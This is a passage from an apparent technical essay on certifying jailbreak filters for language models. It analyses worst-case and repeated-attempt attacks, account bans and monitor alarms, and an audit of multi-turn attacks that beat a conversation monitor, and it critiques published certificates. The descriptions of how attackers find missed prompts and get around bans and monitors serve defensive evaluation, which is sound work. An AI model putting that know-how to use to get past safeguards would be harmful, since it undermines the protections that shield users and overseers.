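A certified rate of 92% does not account for either of two things an attacker can do. Distribution shifts can happen by accident, but an attacker can deliberately shift the prompts toward those the filter misses, and can keep trying for as long as the service allows.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

Theorem 1 holds for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens, but both of its sides are averages over harmful prompts. For an attacker who chooses the prompt as well as the suffix, the guarantee is

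$$\min_{P}\,\min_{|\alpha|\le d}EC(P+\alpha)\;\ge\;\min_{P}F(P).$$

With a deterministic filter, the right-hand side is 1 if the filter flags every prompt and 0 if it misses any. A filter that misses 42 of the 520 AdvBench requests therefore has an average guarantee of 91.9% and a worst-prompt guarantee of zero. An attacker who submits one of those 42 needs no suffix to get the full request past the filter, though the filter may still flag a shortened version of it.

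Someone who picks requests from the list at random needs about 12 tries on average to find one of the 42. Anyone with a copy of the filter can search without sending the service any prompts, then share the result. If a tenth of a service's harmful prompts came from people who knew a missed prompt, the guaranteed rate would fall from 91.9% to 82.7%.

Even a filter with a perfect score on a sample may miss prompts that an attacker could find. The DistilBERT filter's 120 out of 120 is compatible with a miss rate of 2.5%, or 25,000 missed prompts in every million of the same kind. A larger sample with no misses would lower that figure but couldn't bring it to zero. Only testing every prompt on a fixed list can do that, which is possible for the company that must block 200 particular requests.

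With a random filter, the worst-prompt guarantee is the lowest flagging probability of any prompt on the list. The 60,000 calls that Kumar and colleagues made would allow about 115 per prompt. Even if the filter flagged a prompt on all 115 calls, the 95% lower bound on that prompt's flagging probability would be only 97.4%, so the guarantee for the whole list could be no higher than that.

### Bounds for each category of harm

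An evaluator can certify the worst category of prompts, though not the worst prompt in an open population. Suppose a test contains 20 independent prompts in each of ten categories, and the filter misses none of the 200. The overall lower bound is 98.5% at 95% confidence. Each category has only 20 prompts, so its own bound is $0.05^{1/20}\approx 86\%$. For all ten category bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the evaluator can allot each a tenth of $\delta$, which lowers each bound to $0.005^{1/20}$, or about 77%. One miss in a category would then lower its bound to about 68%.

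The evaluator doesn't need the correction if they commit in advance to publishing only the lowest of the ten bounds, as a claim about the weakest category. That bound can be too high only if the bound for the category that is actually weakest is too high, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. So the evaluator can claim that every category has a clean rate of at least 86%. The claim also holds for any mix of categories an attacker might choose, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component.

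Allowing for this attacker requires more prompts. The table shows how many are needed to certify 95% in every category with no misses. The second row uses the 76 types of crime in the benchmark by Tseng and colleagues.

| Categories | Per category, publishing only the lowest bound | Total | Per category, publishing every bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 590 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 76 | 59 | 4,484 | 143 | 10,868 |

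In practice the test has to be even larger to allow for some misses. A filter with a true rate of 99.5% in each of ten categories has only a 5% chance of handling 590 prompts without a miss.

Category bounds protect against an attacker who chooses the kind of harm and then uses a typical prompt of that kind, but not against one who also chooses the wording. A bound of 86% allows the filter to miss up to one prompt in seven within the category, and an attacker who can choose the wording needs to find only one of those.

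### Repeated attempts

If the filter has an independent 92% chance of catching each attempt, it misses at least one of ten attempts with probability $1-0.92^{10}=57\%$. With 100 attempts, the probability is 99.98%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A deterministic filter gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, so an attacker who picks a random prompt and submits it ten times still has an 8% chance of success. Under Theorem 1, adding a different short suffix each time doesn't help either. The certificate is most useful against this kind of attack, since each new suffix would otherwise be another chance. If the attacker switches to an unrelated prompt each time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is again 57%.

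An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request is likely to reword it, and a filter that catches one wording will tend to catch others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a model for such intermediate cases. Each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and these chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The probability that $N$ attempts on a random request all fail is then

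$$\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j},$$

which shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$ when $N$ is large. The correlation between two attempts on the same request is $\rho=1/(a+b+1)$. The table shows the chance of at least one miss for a filter that catches 92% of single attempts.

| How attempts on one request are related | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
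| Independent | 8% | 57% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| Beta model, $\rho=0.1$ | 8% | 44% | 84% | 97% |
| Beta model, $\rho=0.5$ | 8% | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| Same verdict every time | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The averages in the middle rows hide large differences between requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attacks on several chat models with 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over prompts, that chance shrinks much more slowly, because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attackers succeeded on every prompt within the attempts allowed and the average success rate rose much faster than for the other models.

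Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts, again with 159 prompts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6.05 at worst. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average. It assumes that each prompt's observed success rate is its true rate, so it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break. They also found that one attack method was less successful than another at first but overtook it by the 15th attempt, so a single-attempt test can rank threats in the wrong order. They warn that the fitted parameters apply only to the prompts and system tested.

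The Beta model can also fit poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an earlier Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. A Beta model fitted to the first two results predicts about 85% for 100 attempts. So some cases resisted repeated attempts much better than either model predicts.

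In the Beta model, every request has a nonzero chance of succeeding and eventually will if the attacker keeps trying. Erase-and-check with a deterministic filter reduces that chance to exactly zero for every prompt the filter flags, as long as the attacker only adds short suffixes. An evaluator should therefore fit the Beta model to attempts that this guarantee doesn't cover, such as rewordings.

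A random filter gives the attacker a new chance with each submission, even of the same prompt. If it flags a prompt half the time, and no shortened version ever triggers a flag, at least one of ten submissions gets through with probability 99.9%. The service can prevent this by storing the filter's first verdict on each text. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the original prompt whatever suffix the attacker adds, so a stored flag stops every later attempt. But if the filter missed the prompt the first time, the stored verdict lets the prompt through every time.

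### Bans and alerts

If the service closes an account at the first flag, an attacker has to succeed on the first attempt, which happens 8% of the time. If it closes the account at the third flag, the chance of succeeding before then is $1-0.92^3=22\%$, assuming independent attempts. Opening ten accounts under the one-flag rule raises the chance to 57%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

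False alarms make a strict rule impractical. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a person who sends 100 safe prompts has a 95% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent. Banning only at the tenth flag would remove fewer than one in a thousand such users, but an attacker would again have a 57% chance of getting through before being banned.

An alert to a human reviewer does less harm to innocent users. If attempts are independent, 92% of attackers who keep trying until they succeed will trigger at least one flag first, which gives the reviewer a reason to look at the account. But an attacker who starts with a prompt that the filter always misses may trigger no flag. Besides real-time classifiers, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response among its safeguards in a risk report. These can find misuse that a filter missed, but the certificate doesn't measure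 their effect.

Alerts are useful only if they tend to occur in the conversations that cause harm. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of six defenses, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested a conversation monitor against attackers who spread a harmful request over four messages. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations where the attack succeeded and in 15.1% of the 3,474 where it failed. A reviewer looking for successful attacks would have done better to pick conversations at random than to read the flagged ones. The monitor's original publication left the alarm rule open, so Pratap and colleagues had to choose one, and a version with a different rule might do better.

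### Requests outside the threat model

The threat model excludes reworded requests and requests with more than $d$ added tokens. In both cases, erase-and-check may never submit the original prompt $P$ to the filter.

The theorem still applies if we treat the new text, $P'$, as a clean prompt. Erase-and-check submits $P'$ to the filter, so $EC(P')\ge F(P')$, and the same guarantee holds if the attacker adds a short suffix to $P'$. But nobody has measured the clean rate for texts like $P'$, and a rate of 92% on AdvBench is little evidence about it. The bounds for shifted prompts don't help, because they require a limit on the shift and an attacker can shift all the prompts, which makes the unknown share $\lambda=1$ and the guaranteed rate zero.

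An evaluator can collect rewordings of a known type, run the filter on them and compute a bound in the usual way. The resulting certificate covers only that type, so attackers can switch to another. This brings back the cycle of new attacks and new defenses that certification was meant to end.

Developers can instead widen the threat model. Kumar and colleagues extend insertion mode to $k$ separate blocks of added tokens, but the number of texts to check grows in proportion to $(nd)^k$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. On 30 safe prompts, accuracy fell and running time rose much faster with erase length for two blocks than for one. Every version of the method works by deleting tokens, so none can recover a request that the attacker has rewritten. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself for future work.

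### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on requests of this kind. They collected 100 fluent prompts from more than 40 public sources, all with the harmful intent spread through the text. They ran each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The procedure deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end, which is about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average, respectively. An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and people checked some of its labels.

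Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues predicted that deeper deletion would make no difference. The attack succeeded on 79 of 600 model-prompt pairs (13.16%) at each of the three depths, compared with 80 (13.33%) without a defense. This is consistent with Theorem 1, whose guarantee applies only when some deletion recovers a prompt that the filter flags.

The near-identical averages conceal large changes in individual models:

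| Model | Successes in 100 without a defense | Successes in 100 with erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model answer more of them. The increases must come from variation between runs, errors by the judge, or an implementation that does more than block. The same cause may also have affected the results for the other models, so the audit is weak evidence about how many attacks the filter itself stopped.

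The audit also reports a miss rate of 32.16% (95% Wilson interval 27.0% to 37.8%), or 91 misses in the 283 *records* for which every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe. A record is one combination of model, prompt and depth, and there are 1,800 in all. The interval treats the 283 records as independent, although the same prompt on the same model can appear three times, once for each depth.

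Since the success rate was identical at every depth, the three records for each pair are probably near-copies, though they can't all be exact because 283 is not divisible by three. Counting each pair once leaves about 94 observations and widens the interval to roughly 24% to 42%. The interval should probably be wider still, because all six models received the same 100 prompts. Resampling whole prompts, with all their models and depths, would account for both kinds of repetition.

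The 32.16% is also easy to misread. Attacks succeeded in 237 of the 1,800 records, and 146 of those were outside the group of 283. Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if its filter flags any version, so it could not have missed a prompt whose versions were all flagged. The label "unsafe" must therefore mean something other than the filter's verdict, unless the implementation differed from the published method. The useful number for a certificate would be the share of the 100 whole prompts that the filter flags, which neither 13.16% nor 32.16% measures.

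### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the certificate can answer that it was not meant to cover these cases. Kumar and colleagues guarantee only that a short enough attack cannot get a harmful prompt past the defense if the filter would have flagged that prompt without the attack. If the filter would have missed the prompt anyway, the attack did not cause the error. They can add that removing one class of attack is worthwhile even if others remain.

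Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they expect it to make users complacent. They argue that even if certificates are meant for technical readers who know their limits, they will also reach people who don't, particularly in industries that rely on AI.

The defenders are right about the theorem, and it rules out a real threat, because software can generate new suffixes without limit. How much this improves security depends on the easiest attack that remains. With no defense, Granite 4.1 answered 56 of the 100 public prompts, so blocking suffixes would do little to stop someone who can copy one of those prompts. OLMo 3.1 refused all 100 and complied in only 5% of the four-message conversations. If suffixes work on a model like that, they may be the easiest attack left, and a certificate against them would improve security much more.

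## Writing the certificate and checking someone else's

Other people can use a certificate only if they can recompute its number and see what it assumes. The form below has nine entries, with the last column showing example answers for an invented company whose customer assistant uses erase-and-check with a deterministic filter.

| Entry | Why a reader needs it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem and threat model | The guarantee covers only these attacks | Theorem 1; suffixes of up to 20 tokens |
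| Target population and prompt source | The bound applies only to prompts like those sampled | Harmful requests from website customers, counting each account once; random draw from the October 2026 logs |
| Prompts tested, independent prompts, misses | Anyone can recompute the bound from these counts | 300 prompts from 200 accounts; 9 misses, or 6 with one prompt per account |
| Bound, method and $\delta$ | Methods differ, especially near a perfect score | At least 92.4%; one-sided Clopper-Pearson; $\delta=0.05$ in total |
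| Repeats per prompt | Pooled repeats can make a small sample look large | One call per prompt |
| Tuning history | The best of several filters owes part of its score to luck | Ten filters, all fixed before the test |
| Shift assumption | The test prompts can't show how other prompts differ | At most a tenth of harmful requests come through the mobile app, which the test left out |
| Rate on safe prompts | A filter that flags everything has a perfect clean rate | The whole procedure passed 388 of 400 fresh safe requests |
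| Date and version | An update can change the clean rate | Filter 1.3, tested 2 November 2026; expires 30 April 2027 |

The counts matter more than the percentage. A score of 97% gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 92.4% with 100 independent prompts, 94.8% with 300 and 96.4% with 3,000.

### From 97% to 83%

The company's filter missed 9 of the 300 prompts. Some accounts had sent several harmful requests, often rewordings of each other, so the evaluator kept one prompt per account, chosen at random before the test. The filter missed 6 of the 200 independent prompts that remained. The company had tried ten filters on these prompts and picked this one, so each filter gets a tenth of $\delta$. Nobody tested requests from the mobile app, and the company assumes that these make up at most a tenth of the harmful requests it receives.

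| Step | Calculation | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 291 of 300 | 97.0% |
| One-sided 95% bound | 9 misses in 300, $\delta=0.05$ | 94.8% |
| One prompt per account | 6 misses in 200, $\delta=0.05$ | 94.2% |
| Choice among ten filters | 6 misses in 200, $\delta=0.005$ | 92.4% |
| Up to a tenth of requests of an unknown kind | $0.9\times 92.4\%$ | 83.1% |

The three statistical steps together lower the final figure by less than five percentage points, and the untested app lowers it by about nine. Sampling ten times as many website accounts, with the same share of misses, would raise the final figure only to 86.3%. If the company instead drew its 200 accounts from the website and the app together and again found 6 misses, it could drop the assumption and certify 92.4%.

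The company can now state its claim in two sentences. The table sets them beside the kind of claim that often appears in marketing.

| Poor version | Sound version |
|---|---|
| Our assistant is certified 97% safe against jailbreaks. | With 95% confidence, erase-and-check with filter 1.3 flags at least 83% of customers' harmful requests (counting each account once), even with an added suffix of up to 20 tokens, provided that at most a tenth of those requests come through the mobile app. This exact lower bound rests on 200 independent website requests from October 2026, of which the filter missed 6, and allows for a choice among ten filters; the procedure passed 388 of 400 safe requests, and the certificate expires on 30 April 2027 or at any change to the filter. |

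The poor version gives the observed rate as if it were a guarantee. It also extends a theorem about short suffixes to every jailbreak.

### Dividing δ among several estimates

The company could measure the app's share of harmful requests instead of assuming it. Suppose it draws a separate random sample of 400 accounts that sent harmful requests, this time from the whole service, and finds that 24 (6%) used the app. The certificate then depends on two estimates, either of which could be wrong.

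The *union bound* handles this. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. If $L$ is a lower bound on the clean rate with failure probability $\delta_1$, and $U$ is an upper bound on the app's share with failure probability $\delta_2$, then

$$\text{attacked rate}\;\ge\;(1-U)\,L\quad\text{except with probability at most }\delta_1+\delta_2.$$

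The company chooses $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to add up to 0.05. It then divides $\delta_1$ equally among the ten filters. This equal split is the Bonferroni correction, which applies the same rule.

| $\delta_1$ for the clean rate | $\delta_2$ for the app's share | Clean rate at least | App's share at most | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 92.2% | 9.4% | 83.6% |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 91.9% | 8.8% | 83.8% |
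| 0.01 | 0.04 | 91.2% | 8.5% | 83.5% |

The split makes little difference here, so equal shares are a sensible default. The company has to fix the split before it sees the results, because picking the most favorable row afterwards would be another selection. If the two estimates are independent, the exact combined failure probability for the middle row is 4.94% instead of 5%, but that difference is too small to justify assuming independence.

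If the certificate also guarantees a rate on safe prompts, that guarantee needs a share of $\delta$. Passing 388 of 400 safe prompts gives a lower bound of 95.2% at 95% confidence. But if this claim and the claim about harmful requests each have a 5% failure probability, we have only 90% confidence that both are true. The company avoids this in its two-sentence claim by reporting the safe-prompt result as a count.

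An assumption about shift cannot go into $\delta$, because $\delta$ covers only sampling error. Repeating the test on website prompts doesn't change whether the app's share is at most a tenth, as the company assumed. Suppose the app's real share is 30%, and the filter catches none of the app's requests and 97% of the rest. The true catch rate is then 67.9%. Nearly every repeat of the test would still produce a certificate with a higher figure, so the certificate would be false almost every time instead of 5% of the time.

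It is better to publish the bound for several values of the app's share than to include doubt about the assumption in $\delta$. In this example, the certified rate is 92.4% for a share of zero, 87.7% for 5%, 83.1% for 10% and 73.9% for 20%. Someone at the company who is 90% sure of the assumption might propose adding 0.10 to $\delta$, which would give 85% confidence overall, but that figure would rest on a personal judgment that a reader who disagrees could not remove.

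### Three published certificates against the form

Research papers mainly compare methods, and none of the three below was written to certify a working service. Their gaps matter when a vendor or customer quotes a paper's figure as a guarantee.

| Entry | Kumar and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Up to $d$ added tokens, in three modes | Up to $R$ changed tokens in the user's text | No fixed limit; the theorem needs a refusal rate under attack |
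| Prompt source | AdvBench | JailbreakBench and AdvBench | AdvBench |
| Prompts tested | 520 and 120 | 100 and about 104; unclear which figures use which | Not stated |
| Bound on the rate over prompts | None; gives a standard-error formula | None; exact bound for each prompt, $\delta=0.001$ | None |
| Repeats | 60,000 calls over 520 prompts | 100,000 altered copies per prompt | 10 altered copies per prompt in the standard setting |
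| Tuning | 400 separate prompts for DistilBERT | 80/20 split of AdvBench; settings chosen on a validation set | Trains a small network to choose rewriting steps; data not stated |
| Shift assumption | None | None | None |
| Harmless prompts | 97% and 98% passed | 94.1% in one table, 67.9% in another | 1.4 to 3.6 points below the undefended models |

Checking a certificate should start with the theorem, because data cannot correct an error in it. The proof for erase-and-check is short, and it is sound if the implementation recovers the original text.

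The defense of Cheng and colleagues hides a random part of the user's text, keeps $k$ of its $N$ tokens, and records whether the model refuses. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes $r$ tokens, a random copy leaves out all of them with probability

$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Those copies look the same as before the attack. At worst, every other copy changes from refusal to compliance, so the share of refusals can fall by $1-\rho$. Let $p_A$ be the share of refusals before the attack and $p_B=1-p_A$ the share of compliant answers. Refusals keep their majority if $p_A-(1-\rho)>\tfrac12$, which is the same as

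$$p_A-p_B>2(1-\rho).$$

The proof ends with this condition, but the theorem requires only $p_A-p_B>1-2\rho$. That requirement is weaker by 1 and guarantees only that *some* copies still lead to a refusal.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, the defense keeps seven in each copy, and the attacker changes one. The changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model refuses every copy of the clean prompt, $p_A-p_B$ is 1, which exceeds $1-2\times0.3=0.4$, so the theorem certifies the prompt. But an attack that works whenever the changed token is visible wins the vote 70% to 30%.

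Under the correct condition, a defense that keeps half or more of the tokens cannot certify even one changed token. The paper's recommended setting keeps 70%, so its certified figures at that setting are unproven. They don't follow from the weaker condition either. Even if the model refused all 100,000 copies, that condition would certify at most seven changed tokens, while the paper reports a median of eight in one table and an average of 14.6 in another. GCG succeeded against the defense only 1.2% of the time, which is empirical evidence that it may still work well in practice.

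The paper also claims a "deterministic certificate of safety", but each prompt's certificate comes from random copies and may be false with probability up to 0.1%. The paper does well to state its interval method, its $\delta$ and the number of copies, and to let the defense abstain when the evidence for a prompt is too weak. It also breaks its results down by category of harm. Readers can use this detail to find the problem with the theorem.

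The theorem of Lin and colleagues depends on the refusal rate for altered copies of an attacked prompt. The paper never reports this rate, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for any of the models tested. The bound is also loose, although the paper calls it tight. To guarantee a 95% defense success rate with ten copies, it requires a refusal rate of 0.89 per copy, while an exact binomial calculation requires only 0.70. With two copies, the paper's faster setting, the theorem cannot guarantee a defense success rate above 63%, so the low attack success rates measured there are purely empirical.

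A reader can sometimes recover missing counts from the percentages. Every result for the PAIR attack is an even whole percentage, which suggests 50 prompts. When PAIR adapted to each defense on Vicuna, it succeeded 22% of the time against the new defense and 28% against the closest competitor. With 50 prompts, those rates are 11 and 14 successes. The 95% upper bound for 11 of 50 is about 34%, which is above the competitor's 28%, so the test can't show that the new defense is better in this case.

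Cheng and colleagues report certified accuracies of 89.4%, 90.1% and 88.7% under three attacks. If each of 100 prompts were counted once, the percentages would be whole numbers, and no count out of 104 gives 90.1%. If the figures are averages over several runs, the paper should say so. Its text also gives the certified accuracy at the recommended setting as 94.1%, but the table gives 89.4% and lists 94.1% as the accuracy on benign questions.

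A paper's summary often describes a broader population than its body does. Kumar and colleagues write in the body that the filter's accuracy is the certified accuracy "on these prompts", which is correct for a fixed list. But in the abstract they write that the method "certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts". Cheng and colleagues describe their held-out AdvBench prompts as an out-of-distribution test, although they come from the same list as the training prompts and many are probably near-copies of training prompts.

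Kumar and colleagues set a good example in other ways. They print the exact instruction given to Llama 2, publish their code, and present their faster variants separately from the certified method. One of these, GreedyEC, repeatedly deletes the token whose removal gives the text the highest harmfulness score from the filter. It caught over 94% of GCG attacks with nine deletions, which they label an empirical result. Lin and colleagues deserve credit for testing an attacker who knows the defense and for reporting how well each defended model still follows ordinary instructions.

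### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing language models recommends several of the entries on the certificate form, though it was not written for certificates. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

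In its February report on statistical models, NIST goes further and asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. The report demonstrates a model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. That can be worthwhile when comparing many models, but the exact bound is still safer for a certificate.

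The UK's AI Security Institute works on guidance with partners abroad. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint document from a network of ten members that includes the UK and the US. That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to:

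- report uncertainty, for example with standard errors or confidence intervals
- run several trials per item and document the number
- record the model version, the provider, the code version and all settings
- check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample
- keep the data used for tuning separate from the data used for final results

The document calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes when evaluators tune their tests. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. That suits an evaluator who is trying to bring out a model's best performance, but a certificate needs most of the items in the final evaluation. With 300 prompts, the suggested split leaves a final set of 60 to 90, which would support a bound of only 95.1% to 96.7% if there were no misses. Using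 60 prompts for tuning and 240 for certification would raise that bound to 98.8%. The document notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

It also warns that a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests into batches. A filter on a provider's servers may be random even though its developer believes it is deterministic. In that case, Theorem 1 still holds on average, but the all-or-nothing guarantee for each flagged prompt does not. An evaluator can check for this randomness by submitting the same prompts several times on different days.

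An issuer can meet these requests and still produce a weak certificate. For example, it could meet the first by reporting a standard error of zero, which the usual formula gives for a perfect score. The network's document also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. So an issuer who follows the document meets good general standards for running a test, but cannot cite it as approval of a certificate.

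The guidance is less developed on what happens after a test. In a March report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on methods. In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security. That supports putting an expiry date on every certificate, but issuers still have to choose the date.

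In October, Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the UK institute had published technical guidance on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring uplift, or how much AI increases what people can do.

### What level of bound is enough

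The required bound depends on how many misses the service can tolerate. If it receives $H$ harmful requests a month and can tolerate an average of $T$ getting past the filter, it needs

$$L\;\ge\;1-\frac{T}{H}.$$

If there are 1,000 harmful requests a month, tolerating 100 misses requires a bound of 90%, tolerating 10 requires 99%, and tolerating one requires 99.9%. The invented company's 83.1% would fall short of even the 90% requirement, but its 92.4% for website requests would meet it. The company should therefore test the app next rather than collect more website prompts.

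The formula describes average traffic. If a single successful attack would be a disaster, no bound below 100% is enough, because a determined attacker can search for a prompt the filter misses. The company would then need to limit what the assistant can do, however well the filter scores.

A lower bound is also a poor way to choose between two products. A filter that catches all of 59 prompts and one that misses 17 of 520 both have a lower bound of about 95%, but the first bound is low because the test was small, and the second because the filter missed some prompts. A buyer should run both filters on the same prompts and compare the verdicts.

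Many services use several safeguards in a row, so a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past all of them. A modest bound on each one may therefore be enough. Suppose erase-and-check misses at most 17% of harmful requests and a second safeguard misses 20%. If their misses are independent, at most 3.4% of harmful requests get past both.

However, the layers may miss the same requests. If every request that gets past erase-and-check also gets past the second safeguard, the pair still misses 17%. Without evidence about how their misses overlap, the pair's guarantee is only as good as the better layer's. An adversarial suffix could also make the second safeguard miss far more than 20%, so that figure may not belong in the calculation.

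Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this concern is realistic. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded at most 8.6% of the time against erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and the stronger versions of two other defenses. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded 37% to 52% of the time against the same four. It got past erase-and-check 37% of the time and the paper's own defense 38% of the time. Used together, these two defenses would let through about 14% of the attacks if their failures were independent and 37% if they failed on the same prompts. The published totals don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they don't identify the prompts that succeeded against each defense.

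An evaluator can avoid the question by certifying the layers together. If both layers are filters, the developer can run erase-and-check with a combined filter that flags a text whenever either one does. Theorem 1 holds for any filter, so the combination's clean rate is guaranteed under attack. Suppose both filters are fixed in advance and only 2 of 200 independent prompts get past both. The lower bound for the combination is then 96.9%, compared with 94.2% for a single filter that misses 6. This calculation doesn't assume that the filters fail independently, because the evaluator counts the joint misses directly. The combination needs up to twice as many filter calls, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.
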